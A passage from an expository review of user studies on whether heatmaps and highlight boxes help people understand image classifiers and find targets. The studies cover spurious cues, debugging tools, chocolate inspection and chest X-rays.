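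Display settings can therefore make the same map look better or worse. For oversized maps, participants preferred higher cut-offs, which hide the fainter heat and shrink the marked area towards the object. This is harmless if the faint heat is noise, but the cut-off that people find most convincing may also hide evidence. In the earlier example with 100 cells, a cut-off at half the peak hid the cue that the classifier used.

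### Guessing a heatmap's target

In *Disentangling Hallucinations*, Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can tell what a heatmap is about. They worked mainly with vision-language models, which score how well a text matches an image. A heatmap for such a model marks the regions that supposedly raise the score for a prompt such as "dog". An obvious fault of these maps is that they may highlight the animals in a photograph of a horse and a dog even when the prompt is "sheep".

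The researchers trace this to the way the models represent text. Each prompt becomes a list of numbers, or vector, and related words have vectors that point in similar directions. If $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors for an absent object $B$ and a present object $A$, and the map depends linearly on the text vector, then

$$V_B=\cos(\theta)\,V_A+V_{B\perp A}$$

where $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the maps for the two prompts and $V_{B\perp A}$ comes from the part of $B$'s vector that has nothing in common with $A$'s. The "sheep" map therefore contains a fainter copy of the "horse" map. The average cosine between the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes was 0.59, so the copy need not be very faint. This is only part of the explanation, however. Across five attribution methods, the similarity of the prompts had a correlation of just 0.18 to 0.35 with the amount of heat for absent objects.

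Bilgiç and colleagues try to reduce the problem by removing from the prompt's vector whatever it shares with a list of other words, then computing the map from what remains. According to Yang and colleagues' theory, this should help, because people can choose between two labels only if the map looks more like what they expect for one label than what they expect for the other.

In the user study, 200 people each saw 31 heatmaps on photographs that contained at least two kinds of object. They didn't know the prompt and had to say which class the model was focusing on, choosing from two objects in the picture and "None of them". They also rated their confidence and, after seeing the correct answer, how well the map had helped them understand it.

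People guessed the prompt more accurately with the corrected maps, and their confidence and ratings also rose. Based on the published test statistics, the correction explains about 7% of the variation in accuracy left after accounting for differences between attribution methods, but only 2% of the corresponding variation in confidence. Confidence therefore improved less clearly than accuracy.

The user study's design favoured the corrected maps. The list of words to remove consisted of two objects in the picture and one that was absent, so the correction separated almost exactly the answers participants had to choose between. A developer who doesn't know which labels a user might confuse would have to use a longer, less specific list.

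Participants also seem to have learned how to tell when an object is absent. *Welcome to the Experiment*, apparently the first page they saw, explains that blue means low attention and red means high attention. It also says that the map for a missing object may look scattered or random, and that the correct answer is then "None of them". The study therefore measured how well people apply a rule they have just read, and untrained users might do worse.

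Answers counted as correct only if they matched the prompt, and nobody checked which region had raised the model's score. If the horse raises the score for "sheep", a map that marks the horse is faithful, but a participant who answers "horse" is marked wrong. In separate tests on other photographs, Bilgiç and colleagues inserted and deleted pixels and scored the results with the original prompt. The corrected maps were about as faithful as the originals for one method and somewhat more faithful for three others, which suggests that the correction does more than make maps easier to read.

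## Do heatmaps help people identify the regions a classifier used?

In the experiment by Bilgiç and colleagues, participants guessed which object a heatmap was about. A correct guess shows that the participant read the map correctly, but not that they know what the classifier used. If a map of the boat classifier is unfaithful, someone can correctly report that it highlights the hull and still be wrong about the evidence behind the classification.

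A rough calculation shows how far apart the two can be. If a map marks the true evidence in a share $f$ of images, and a person who relies on the map alone reads it correctly in a share $r$, that person will identify the evidence in about

$$f\times r$$

of them. With $f=0.6$ and $r=0.9$ that is 54%. Researchers who grade the answers against the map measure only $r$ and would report 90%. To learn about the evidence, they need a reference that comes from the classifier's behaviour. They also need a comparison group that sees no map, because people can often guess the evidence from the photograph.

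The ideal experiment would plant a cue, confirm that the classifier uses it, and ask people with and without heatmaps to mark the region the classifier relied on. The user studies that come closest each replace some part of this design. They ask people about covered regions, relevant attributes or expected outputs, or only whether the classifier should be used, rather than asking them to mark a region.

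### Choosing between occluded images

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, tested whether ordinary heatmaps help people predict a classifier's behaviour. They gave 60 engineering students ten ImageNet photographs, each with the label that VGGNet, a convolutional network, had assigned to it. For each photograph, the students saw two copies with different parts covered and predicted which one the network would give the original label more confidently. They answered once without an explanation and once with one.

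The researchers split the participants into three groups. One saw Grad-CAM maps, and another saw maps from I-GOS, which uses optimization to search for the most influential region. The third saw a structured attention graph, which starts from up to three small regions that are each enough for a confident classification. Below each region, the graph shows how removing one more patch changes the network's confidence.

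The network's real score for each copy determined the correct answers. On average, participants got 8.6 of the 10 questions right with the graphs, 5.4 with I-GOS and 5.3 with Grad-CAM. Guessing would give 5. If the groups were equal in size, the two heatmap averages have standard errors of about 0.25, so neither is clearly better than guessing. Participants' answers before seeing any explanation were also close to random.

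One reason for this result is that a heatmap gives each region its own value, while a classifier may use regions in combination. Suppose one classifier outputs "goldfinch" only if the image shows both the head and the wing, and another does so if the image shows at least one of them. The table gives their outputs, with 1 for "goldfinch".

| Visible regions | Classifier that needs both | Classifier that needs either |
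|---|---|---|
| Head and wing | 1 | 1 |
| Head only | 0 | 1 |
| Wing only | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Uncovering either the head or the wing raises the average output by 0.5 for both classifiers, from 0 to 0.5 for one and from 0.5 to 1 for the other. If LIME counts all four copies equally, it therefore assigns each region a weight of 0.5 for both classifiers, and the two heatmaps are identical. But covering the head changes the output of only one classifier, and even a person who reads the heatmaps perfectly can't tell which one.

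The comparison is somewhat tilted towards the graphs, because they display the network's confidence for partly covered images, which is nearly what participants were asked about, and because participants could click on an answer to highlight the matching parts of the graph. Another 40 participants used versions without the clicking or without the graph structure and scored lower, but the graph without clicking was still significantly better than both heatmaps. People with the right information could evidently do the task, so it is harder to blame the heatmap groups' results on the participants.

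Heatmap users were also about as confident in their incorrect answers as in their correct ones. Shitole and colleagues covered regions in black, so the reference has the usual weakness of tests on altered images.

A 2025 pilot study found a similar result for LIME. It tested LIMEtree, a variant that replaces LIME's weighted sum with a decision tree and can therefore represent combinations of regions. Eight people used both methods on photographs with three objects, such as a cat, a dog and a ball, and judged whether the presence of one object raised, lowered or did not affect the neural network's confidence in another. The study again scored answers against the network's behaviour, and participants answered 25% more of the questions correctly with LIMEtree than with LIME.

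All eight participants found LIME easy or very easy to use and the tree difficult or very difficult to read. The LIMEtree paper suggests that people may have misread LIME's maps and been overconfident. The pilot is weak evidence about whether LIME's maps helped, because it had so few participants and no separate group that worked without explanations. It does suggest that people can find a map easy to use while drawing the wrong conclusions from it.

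### Which attributes did the classifier use?

*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) had the best-established reference of these studies, although it didn't test an ordinary heatmap. It used generated pictures of two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. Leg position defines the species. Colour gives extra information in ambiguous cases, and block shape is also correlated with species. Background and posture are unrelated to species.

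A program draws the pictures, so the researchers could change one attribute at a time and record how their classifier responded. The classifier was an invertible neural network, which can turn its internal features back into an image. Changing the legs reversed 41.7% of its answers. The researchers also measured how consistently each change pushed the score in one direction, using $R^2$, the share of the variation in the score that a straight line explains.

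The 240 participants each saw one of three explanations. The baseline group saw a grid of 50 pictures in five columns, sorted by how strongly the classifier favoured one species. The counterfactual group saw how a picture would have to change for the classifier to change its answer. The concept group saw sets of pictures in which highlighted regions marked patterns the network had learned. Participants then rated five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the classifier. After exclusions, 192 people remained.

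| Attribute | Answers reversed | $R^2$ | Correct rating | Baseline | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 41.7% | 0.93 | relevant | 86% | 100% | 46% |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.75 | relevant | 59% | 82% | 32% |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.31 | relevant | 93% | 90% | 32% |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.01 | irrelevant | 96% | 79% | 19% |
| Posture | 3.5–3.6% | 0.00 | irrelevant | 70% | 71% | 32% |

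Overall accuracy was 80.8% with the baseline and 84.5% with counterfactuals, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With concepts it was about 32%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Four in five people in the concepts group wrongly called the background relevant, and two thirds called the colour irrelevant. The highlights seem to have misled them.

The participants' comments suggest why. One noticed that the highlights covered the animal but not the background, "so it could be because of color, shape or rotation". All three attributes belong to the same pixels, so a highlight can't distinguish between them. Others expected the system to highlight a relevant feature completely and in every picture. When the highlight covered the whole animal, they concluded that the legs didn't matter.

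This is only indirect evidence about heatmaps. The concepts were coarse, on an 8 × 8 grid, and even the five that the researchers selected correlated only weakly with the classifier's output. A sharp, faithful heatmap might have drawn more attention to the legs, but it would still have marked colour and shape in the same place, and the grid of plain pictures would be hard to outperform.

In an earlier test of the baseline with 50 people, 86% recognised the legs as relevant but only 49% recognised the colour, which left room for improvement. *Two4Two* (2021), which introduced the pictures, reports similar results for 30 people who saw example pictures without heatmaps: 83% found the main feature, 43% the colour bias and 47% a bias in the blocks' rotation. In the main study, counterfactuals raised the figure for colour, but they also changed the background slightly, and some participants took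 that as a sign that the background mattered.

It is also not entirely clear which ratings are correct. Changing the posture reversed almost as many of the classifier's answers as changing the block shape. Sixt and colleagues count posture as irrelevant because changing it did not shift the score in a consistent direction, but rating it relevant is defensible, at least if "relevant" means that a change can alter the output.

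### Naming features and predicting outputs

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could apply what they learned from heatmaps to new photographs. They adapted VGG16, a version of VGGNet, to recognise the 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC, and used LRP to produce the heatmaps. Each of the 64 participants predicted whether the network would detect a cat or a horse in 14 photographs.

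For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar examples and the network's classification of each. Six were correct detections, three were missed animals and three were false detections. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps for the examples, but never for the photograph itself. Independently of this, half of all participants saw the network's numerical scores.

People with heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the network's outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for people without them. The difference was only just significant ($p=0.045$) and was less than one photograph out of 14. The scores made no significant difference, and neither heatmaps nor scores affected confidence. The study compared people's predictions with the network's real outputs, so it measured whether they could anticipate its behaviour but not whether they knew which region produced each output.

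Participants predicted that the network would be correct in 67.3% of cases, but it was correct on only 42.9% of the photographs, so they did well on its successes and worse than chance on its errors. Always answering that the network would detect the animal would have scored 10 out of 14, or 71%, because the set contained no photographs on which it correctly detected nothing. Neither group reached that score on average.

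The heatmaps had a much larger effect on what people wrote. Alqaraawi and colleagues also asked people which features the network was sensitive to, and sorted the answers into two groups. The first group was features on or near the animal that a heatmap could highlight, such as ears, legs or a saddle, and the second was general attributes such as colour, lighting, image quality and background. The first group made up 83.9% of the answers from people who saw heatmaps and 54.6% of the answers from people who didn't.

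This result doesn't show that the heatmap group knew more about the evidence the network used. Nobody measured whether the network used the legs or the ears, so there was no correct answer to compare participants' answers with. The researchers checked only whether participants named the kind of thing a heatmap could show, not whether the maps they had seen showed it. They also classed the background as a general attribute, although a heatmap can highlight it. A participant who noticed heat on the trees behind a horse, and correctly suspected that the network used them, would therefore have lowered the heatmap group's figure.

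The heatmaps did change what people thought about. Participants mentioned legs, tails and outlines more often, and colour and background less often. This helps if the network relies on legs, but if it relies on contrast, the heatmap may draw attention away from the real cause, a risk the researchers point out.

### Snow behind the wolves

The best-known evidence that heatmaps expose a flawed classifier comes from a 2016 experiment in which LIME's developers deliberately trained one. This simple classifier used features from Google's Inception network to distinguish wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, all the wolves stood in snow and none of the huskies did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal.

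The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, which were correct except for a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students described how they thought the classifier worked and said whether they trusted it, then did so again after seeing the same photographs with LIME's highlights.

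| | Before the highlights | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

The students' answers were judged against the evidence the classifier actually used, which the developers had established by checking its behavior. At least 13 students named snow only after seeing the highlights, which is a large effect. Part of it may come from looking at the same ten photographs a second time, because no comparison group viewed them twice without highlights. The study also didn't include a sound classifier, so nobody knows how many students would have named snow even if the classifier had ignored it.

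Snow was also unusually easy to identify. It covers a large area, has an obvious name and is a familiar example of a background cue. Both mistakes were consistent with the classifier using it, and 12 students had already thought of it without help.

### Warned and unwarned participants

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added the missing comparisons. They planted three kinds of cue in training images: a text tag like those on hospital scans, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. To verify that a classifier used a cue $c$ that stood for class $j$, they took images that the classifier had assigned to other classes and added the cue:

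$$\text{spurious score}=P\big(\text{answer for } x+c \text{ is } j \mid \text{answer for } x \text{ is not } j\big)$$

A classifier counted as flawed if the score was above 0.85, and as normal if the score was below 0.1 for every cue and class. This establishes more firmly than the husky study did which evidence a classifier used.

In their user study, 200 people judged dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine learning model. The researchers warned a randomly chosen group of participants about possible spurious cues. Participants saw the classifiers' outputs either alone or with one of three types of explanation. SmoothGrad is a heatmap method that averages the input gradient over noisy copies of an image. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a predefined concept, such as stripes. The third method lists the training images that most influenced an output.

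Participants then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the classifier for use. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal, not warned | Normal, warned | Flawed, not warned | Flawed, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

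Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led unwarned participants to reject a flawed classifier, and that only TCAV led warned participants to do so. This is right if rejection means a median rating below 3. But with or without a warning, the heatmap group rated the flawed classifier one point below the normal one, while people who saw only outputs rated it no lower. The heatmaps may therefore have raised some doubt, though not enough for a clear decision. The warning didn't change the heatmap group's median rating of the flawed classifier.

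The rating also measures detection only indirectly. A participant could find the tag and still consider the classifier good enough, or reject it for an unrelated reason. Sixt and colleagues avoided this kind of question because people in their pilot studies called a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

A separate comparison without participants helps explain the weak result. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely each heatmap matched an ideal map that marked only the cue, using a similarity index on which identical images score 1. For the flawed dog-breed classifier, SmoothGrad scored 0.76 when the cue was a tag but only 0.30 when it was a blurred background, so a person looking for the blur would have seen little sign of it in the heatmap.

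The tag had the opposite problem, because SmoothGrad's map highlighted it almost as strongly when the classifier didn't use it. When the researchers added the tag to images for the normal classifier, which ignored it, the map still scored 0.73. Clark and colleagues found a similar result with watermarks. It may therefore be reasonable for a participant to distrust such a map and not reject the classifier because of it.

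The researchers also compared maps of flawed and normal classifiers on images without the cue, to imitate a developer who doesn't know what to look for. No map could mark the tag in these images, since it wasn't there. SmoothGrad's maps for the dog breeds had a fairly low similarity of 0.41, so they did differ, but a developer usually has no second classifier to compare with.

### Maps designed to reveal the answer

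Poor heatmaps could explain some of these results. Im, Andreas and Zhou tried to rule this out in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023) by constructing "oracle" maps from simple rules meant to give away the right answer. They recruited 43 people with some machine learning experience, excluded one, and divided the rest among seven groups of about six.

In one task, participants compared two versions of ResNet18, a small convolutional network, both supposedly built to detect buses and trains. The researchers trained one on correct labels and the other on data in which photographs of cars, vans or trucks replaced every positive example, so it actually detected those vehicles. After seeing 32 examples, participants judged which network was more likely to be right about each of 12 photographs and answered three questions about which one to deploy. In the other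 task, they predicted whether blurring a rectangle 60% as wide and 60% as tall as the photograph would change the correctly trained network's answer.

Some groups saw heatmaps only during the examples and others saw them during the questions as well. A comparison group saw none.

| Heatmaps | Choosing a network | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
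| SmoothGrad, throughout | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM, throughout | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, throughout | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences from the comparison group was significant after correction for the number of tests. A useful effect is still possible, because each figure has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. The largest differences were in opposite directions, since accuracy was higher than in the comparison group when people saw SmoothGrad maps only in the examples, and lower when they saw them throughout.

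The oracle maps used a code instead of showing the evidence behind the networks' outputs. In the first task, a highlighted vehicle meant that the network had detected a bus or train, and a highlight on some other object meant that it hadn't. The correct answers to both tasks came from the networks' real outputs, but participants had to work out the code before an oracle map could help them, and many didn't. One decided that a network was looking for "long horizontal smears", and another that it preferred smooth lines. The oracle maps contained enough information for the first task, so they set an upper limit on what a heatmap could convey there. They are a poor guide to how much people would learn from a map they understood.

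Im and colleagues report that explanations nevertheless helped people describe the networks, but their figures support this for only one task. When asked how the two networks differed, 41.7% of people with oracle maps (5 of 12) mentioned the false detections of cars, compared with 16.7% without maps (1 of 6) and 12.5% with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between the first two groups about 30% of the time.

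In the blurring task, by contrast, people without maps were more likely to describe the most useful pattern. If the network found no bus or train in a photograph, it would still find none after the photograph was blurred. Five of the six people without maps described this pattern, compared with 4 of 12 with oracle maps and only 3 of 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. The gap between people without maps and those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM is hard to attribute to chance, even with such small groups. People with maps wrote instead about viewing angles or streaks of colour.

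This may have happened because the maps encouraged people to study one photograph at a time. Among those who saw maps only in the examples, 38.9% said they had compared new photographs with similar earlier ones, but only 5.6% of those who had maps throughout said so. In the blurring task, people could see the pattern in the list of outputs, and the heatmaps may have distracted them from it.

Incorrect training labels may be particularly hard to find with heatmaps, because a classifier can rely on the right object and still mislabel it. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes a test in which a neural network, standing in for the user, learned to detect this fault in a dog-breed classifier. The network was over 95% accurate given the photograph and the classifier's answer, but only 50% to 65% accurate given the photograph and a heatmap. This result is only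 suggestive, because a person might notice something that a network misses.

### Which cues people find

People identify a cue best when it is visible and confined to one place, and when they already have some reason to suspect it. The snow met these conditions. Tags and stripes are also visible and local, and the heatmaps in Adebayo and colleagues' comparison marked them well. The blurred background was harder to identify because the heatmaps hardly marked it. The colour of the invented animals was harder because a highlight can't show which property of an area matters.

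A heatmap shows location, so its usefulness depends on how much the location reveals about the cause. Heat on a patch of snow suggests that the classifier used the snow, since the patch contains little else. Heat on a red boat could mean that it used the colour, the outline, the texture of the paint or the position in the frame. Image properties such as lighting, contrast or the sepia tone that LIME can't express may have no particular location to mark. Alqaraawi and colleagues recommend showing measures of such general properties alongside the heatmap.

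Suspicion matters partly because someone has to choose which maps to look at. If a hospital tag appears on 5% of scans and a developer inspects 12 at random, the chance of seeing even one tag is

$$1-0.95^{12}\approx 0.46$$

A developer who already suspects that the classifier uses the tag can select scans that have one. Adebayo and colleagues advise doing this and computing the map for the class the tag may indicate, because a map for another class may not show the problem.

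Expectations also affect how people interpret a map. If belief projection is right, a map that marks an unexpected region may look like noise or a mistake by the classifier. Many participants in Sixt and colleagues' study expected every picture to agree with a hypothesis. Most of them missed the colour bias, because some blue animals were Stretchies and some were Peekies. Others who thought in terms of tendencies handled such exceptions better.

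This pattern comes mostly from comparing studies that differ in many other ways. No experiment showed the same people heatmaps for a local cue and a colour cue of equal strength, with and without a warning. The husky study is a partial exception, because about half of its students named the snow only after seeing the highlights. People can evidently find a cue they did not suspect if it is large, easy to name and present in most of the images.

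### The case for heatmaps in debugging

People who use heatmaps for debugging can reply that these experiments set the wrong task. A developer can use a map to guess which object the classifier used and then test that guess, for example by removing the object from the photograph, so she rarely has to draw a conclusion from a few maps alone.

In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 machine learning practitioners to design a debugging tool, and then watched 18 practitioners use it on a classifier of bird species. The tool combined performance figures, example images, heatmaps and summaries of the features the classifier used across many images. In one illustration, the classifier recognises gila woodpeckers by the cactus they sit on.

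The practitioners interviewed wanted heatmaps to judge whether a classifier used relevant features. They would begin with one image, form a hypothesis and check it on others. Some asked for statistics, such as how often the cactus accounted for the answer "gila woodpecker". These would show whether a single local explanation is typical.

Two thirds of the practitioners who used the tool identified bugs, typically by using several kinds of explanation. This supports using heatmaps as one part of a process, but no group worked without them, so their own contribution is unknown. Some participants also misread the explanations and settled on the wrong bug because it fitted what they already believed. Participants were again judged on whether they found a fault in the classifier, and they did not have to mark the region the classifier used in each image.

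An invented example shows why the follow-up test matters so much. Suppose one in ten classifiers relies on a hospital tag, and a heatmap marks the tag for 90% of those that do and 70% of those that don't. After seeing heat on the tag, a developer should put the probability that the classifier relies on it at

$$\frac{0.9\times0.1}{0.9\times0.1+0.7\times0.9}=0.125$$

The map has raised the probability that the classifier relies on the tag only from 10% to 12.5%, so if she announces a shortcut on that evidence alone, she will usually be wrong. The map is still useful because it gave her something she can easily test, by removing the tag from a few dozen scans and running the classifier again. This argument is weaker for a suspicion about texture or body shape, which takes much more effort to check.

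It also assumes that developers use heatmaps and run the tests. For *Faulty or Ready?* (2023), Balayn and colleagues gave 18 practitioners a hypothetical image classifier and asked how they would decide whether to deploy it. Most didn't know the research on debugging such models, and they generally didn't rely on its tools. They found and corrected some faults with their own methods, but often missed others.

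## Do highlighted regions help people find the target in an image?

A factory inspector or a radiologist, unlike a developer debugging a classifier, usually wants to find a target in the image, such as a crack or a tumour. The reference region is then the target itself, and a highlight is useful if it helps them find the target faster or keeps them from overlooking it.

### Highlights as search cues

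A search cue only has to be in the right place often enough, so it doesn't have to be faithful to any classifier. A separate program that outlines boats, or a colleague who circles them, would help someone find a boat as well as a heatmap would.

Psychologists studied such marks long before anyone computed heatmaps. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) reviews about thirty years of experiments on mammograms, luggage X-rays and military surveillance images. Accurate cues usually help a lot, but inaccurate ones do a lot of harm. When a cue marks the wrong place, people often miss a target elsewhere in the image, an effect called attentional tunnelling. In one mammography experiment, cues on healthy tissue led readers to conclude that patients with cancer did not have it.

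Stronger cues also seem riskier. In an experiment on radiological images, solid circles around the marked area helped people find tumours inside it more than dashed circles did, but people then found fewer tumours outside it.

It isn't obvious why a wrong cue should do so much damage. Suppose an inspector checks 81 chocolate bars one at a time in random order, and one of them is faulty. On average she finds it at the 41st bar. Now suppose that a box marks the faulty bar with probability $q$ and that she checks the marked bar first. The expected number of bars she checks is

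$$q\cdot 1+(1-q)\cdot 41.5 = 41.5-40.5\,q$$

With $q=0.8$ that is about 9 bars. A wrong box adds only half a bar to her search on average, and a box saves time as long as it is right more often than chance, which is one time in 81. But this assumes that she keeps searching when the marked bar is intact.

### Two experiments on chocolate

Müller and colleagues asked thirty participants to inspect photographs of a mould with 81 chocolate bars. In two thirds of the trials, one bar had a small defect, such as an air bubble, a hair or a fracture. Before each photograph, participants saw a message for 1.5 seconds saying whether the AI had classified the chocolate as faulty or okay. They then had five seconds to decide for themselves.

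In one block of 90 trials, participants saw only this verdict. In another block, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the verdict was "faulty". The order of the two blocks varied between participants. The researchers wrote the verdicts and placed the boxes instead of using a real classifier, so that they could control how often each kind of error occurred.

| Kind of trial | Share of trials | Fault | Verdict | Box |
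|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | 46.7% | yes | faulty | on the fault |
| Misplaced box | 10% | yes | faulty | on an intact bar |
| Miss | 10% | yes | okay | none |
| Correct rejection | 23.3% | no | okay | none |
| False alarm | 10% | no | faulty | on an intact bar |

The verdict was right in 80% of trials, and both the verdict and the box were right in 70%. Participants did not know these rates. For each trial with a box, other participants saw a matching trial without one. The baseline for a misplaced box is therefore a faulty mould shown with a correct verdict and no box, not unaided inspection.

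The second experiment, with thirty new participants, made the task harder and more uniform. The researchers used only fractures, which people had missed or misjudged in 45% of trials in the first experiment, and dropped bubbles and nuts, which they had got wrong in only 4%. They also removed differences in lighting by copying one bar to all 81 positions and raised the number of trials per block to 150.

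The table gives errors and decision times, first with the verdict alone and then with boxes.

| Kind of trial | Errors, experiment 1 | Errors, experiment 2 | Seconds, experiment 1 | Seconds, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | 19.3% → 5.0% | 32.7% → 1.9% | 1.6 → 1.1 | 3.2 → 1.2 |
| Misplaced box | 17.2% → 27.4% | 29.3% → 54.1% | 1.6 → 1.7 | 3.1 → 2.9 |
| Miss | 23.3% → 25.9% | 43.1% → 50.9% | 1.6 → 1.5 | 3.2 → 3.0 |
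| Correct rejection | 1.9% → 1.1% | 2.8% → 2.2% | 2.6 → 2.3 | 3.7 → 3.5 |
| False alarm | 7.9% → 8.1% | 9.5% → 6.7% | 2.9 → 2.4 | 4.1 → 3.1 |

Boxes on the fault nearly eliminated errors in the second experiment and cut decision time by more than half. Misplaced boxes raised errors from 29% to 54% but did not significantly change decision time. Both effects were larger in the harder experiment, as earlier research on cues would suggest.

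Boxes helped overall because correct ones were much more common than misplaced ones. Over all trials, they lowered the error rate from 14.3% to 8.7% in the first experiment and from 24.3% to 12.5% in the second. At the second experiment's error rates, boxes would reduce errors on faulty moulds that received a correct verdict as long as no more than about 55% of the boxes were misplaced. That threshold is only a rough guide, because people would probably treat the boxes differently if half of them were wrong.

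The effects on the other trials were smaller. False boxes on intact moulds made people faster without significantly changing their errors, probably because an intact bar is easy to recognise. People were also slightly faster to accept a correct "okay" in the block with boxes, although the screen looked the same in both blocks. Knowing that the system could mark faults may have made an unmarked image more reassuring. When "okay" was wrong, the increase in errors was not significant in either experiment.

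### Where people looked

Müller and colleagues also tracked participants' eye movements, which help to explain the errors. The next table gives the share of trials in which people looked at the fault, again with the verdict alone and with boxes.

| Kind of trial | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | 85.6% → 98.4% | 73.5% → 93.9% |
| Misplaced box | 85.8% → 75.5% | 74.9% → 53.6% |
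| Miss | 83.9% → 83.9% | 68.9% → 68.4% |

When the box was misplaced, people in the second experiment spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box. Their decisions were no faster overall because they also spent time on the box. It seems people often checked the marked bar, saw nothing wrong and cut their search short.

Most of the extra errors probably occurred because people never looked at the fault. The share of trials in which people looked at it fell by 21 percentage points, and errors rose by 25 points. If people had mainly seen the fault and dismissed it, the rise in errors would have been much larger than the drop in looking.

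Only a few participants stopped searching almost immediately, and most searched at least part of the mould. There was no sign that anyone trusted the AI blindly. Anyone who did would have done very well on these trials, because the AI's verdict of "faulty" was correct and only the box was wrong.

An intact bar inside the box was poor evidence that the mould was intact, because misplaced boxes and false alarms were equally common. A participant who found no damage in the box and answered "okay" without searching further would have been right half the time.

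Müller and colleagues compare this with a photograph that an AI labels "dog" while highlighting the grass. Nobody would conclude that the picture contains no dog, because the dog is easy to see. Searching 81 bars for a hairline fracture takes much more effort, so people may judge the classification only by the highlighted evidence. They may also not have known that a correct classification can come with a wrong explanation.

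So faithfulness matters somewhat even to someone who only wants to find the fault. People took the box as the reason for the verdict and rejected the verdict when the reason looked false. A real system could produce such a box because its attribution method is unfaithful or because its classifier relied on a shadow and happened to be right. The inspector can't tell which happened, and either way the box makes a correct warning less believable.

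When the system used boxes, errors were about as common after a misplaced box (54.1%) as after a failure to warn (50.9%). Müller and colleagues therefore argue that a misplaced box is no worse than no warning. It looks harmful compared with a correct verdict shown without a box, after which the error rate was 29.3%. This suggests showing the verdict alone when the classifier is reliable but its highlights are not.

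The numbers may not carry over to a factory. Faults are usually much rarer there, and inspectors have more practice than the participants, who came from a university's volunteer pool. Each mould also had at most one fault. Müller and colleagues report that in a related experiment with several faults per mould, a small group of participants stopped looking for more faults once a highlight had shown them one.

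### Boxes on chest X-rays

A 2024 experiment tested a similar kind of box on 220 physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice was correct on six of the X-rays and incorrect on two.

The type of explanation was one of two factors the study varied. One group saw boxes around the regions that had supposedly led to the advice. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis, with a note that the AI had found the patient's image similar to it. The researchers' own radiologists prepared both kinds of explanation.

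| Advice | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with a similar case | Seconds with boxes | Seconds with a similar case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% | 19.0 | 22.7 |
| Incorrect | 23.6% | 26.1% | 19.6 | 23.5 |

Physicians shown boxes were more accurate when the advice was correct, and faster whether or not it was. When the advice was incorrect, about three quarters of the answers were wrong in both groups. The 2.5-point difference between the groups could easily be chance, because its standard error is about four points even if all the answers are treated as independent. For the same reason, boxes could have done considerable harm in these cases without the experiment detecting it.

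The researchers also measured how quickly physicians came to agree or disagree with the advice, which they called simple trust. Physicians with boxes agreed more readily, whether the advice was correct or incorrect. So the boxes seem to have helped partly by making physicians accept the advice with less checking, which is only an advantage if the advice is right. Physicians did not rate the boxes as significantly more useful than the similar cases, so they may not have noticed the effect.

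Who benefited from the boxes depended on the AI's displayed confidence, which ranged from 65% to 94%. When the advice was correct, boxes clearly helped radiologists only at low displayed confidence, and the other physicians only at high displayed confidence. The effect of confidence is hard to separate from that of precision, because the researchers drew more precise boxes for high-confidence advice.

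No group received the AI's advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the boxes improved on the advice alone or the similar cases distracted people from it.

Neither this experiment nor the chocolate experiments tested an attribution method. People who knew where the fault or abnormality was placed all the boxes, so the results show how a neat, deliberately placed mark affects a viewer. A real classifier's heatmap can be blurred, cover several places or miss the target altogether, and these experiments don't measure how often that happens.

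### How well computed maps mark lesions

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared maps from seven attribution methods, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, with a benchmark of regions marked by radiologists. The study covered ten conditions, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, including lung lesions and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). It did not test whether the maps help people reading the X-rays.

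Grad-CAM generally localized the conditions best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the human benchmark. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on small abnormalities and on those with complicated shapes. But radiologists would probably need the most help finding small lesions, just as people in the chocolate experiments gained most from boxes when the fault was hard to see.

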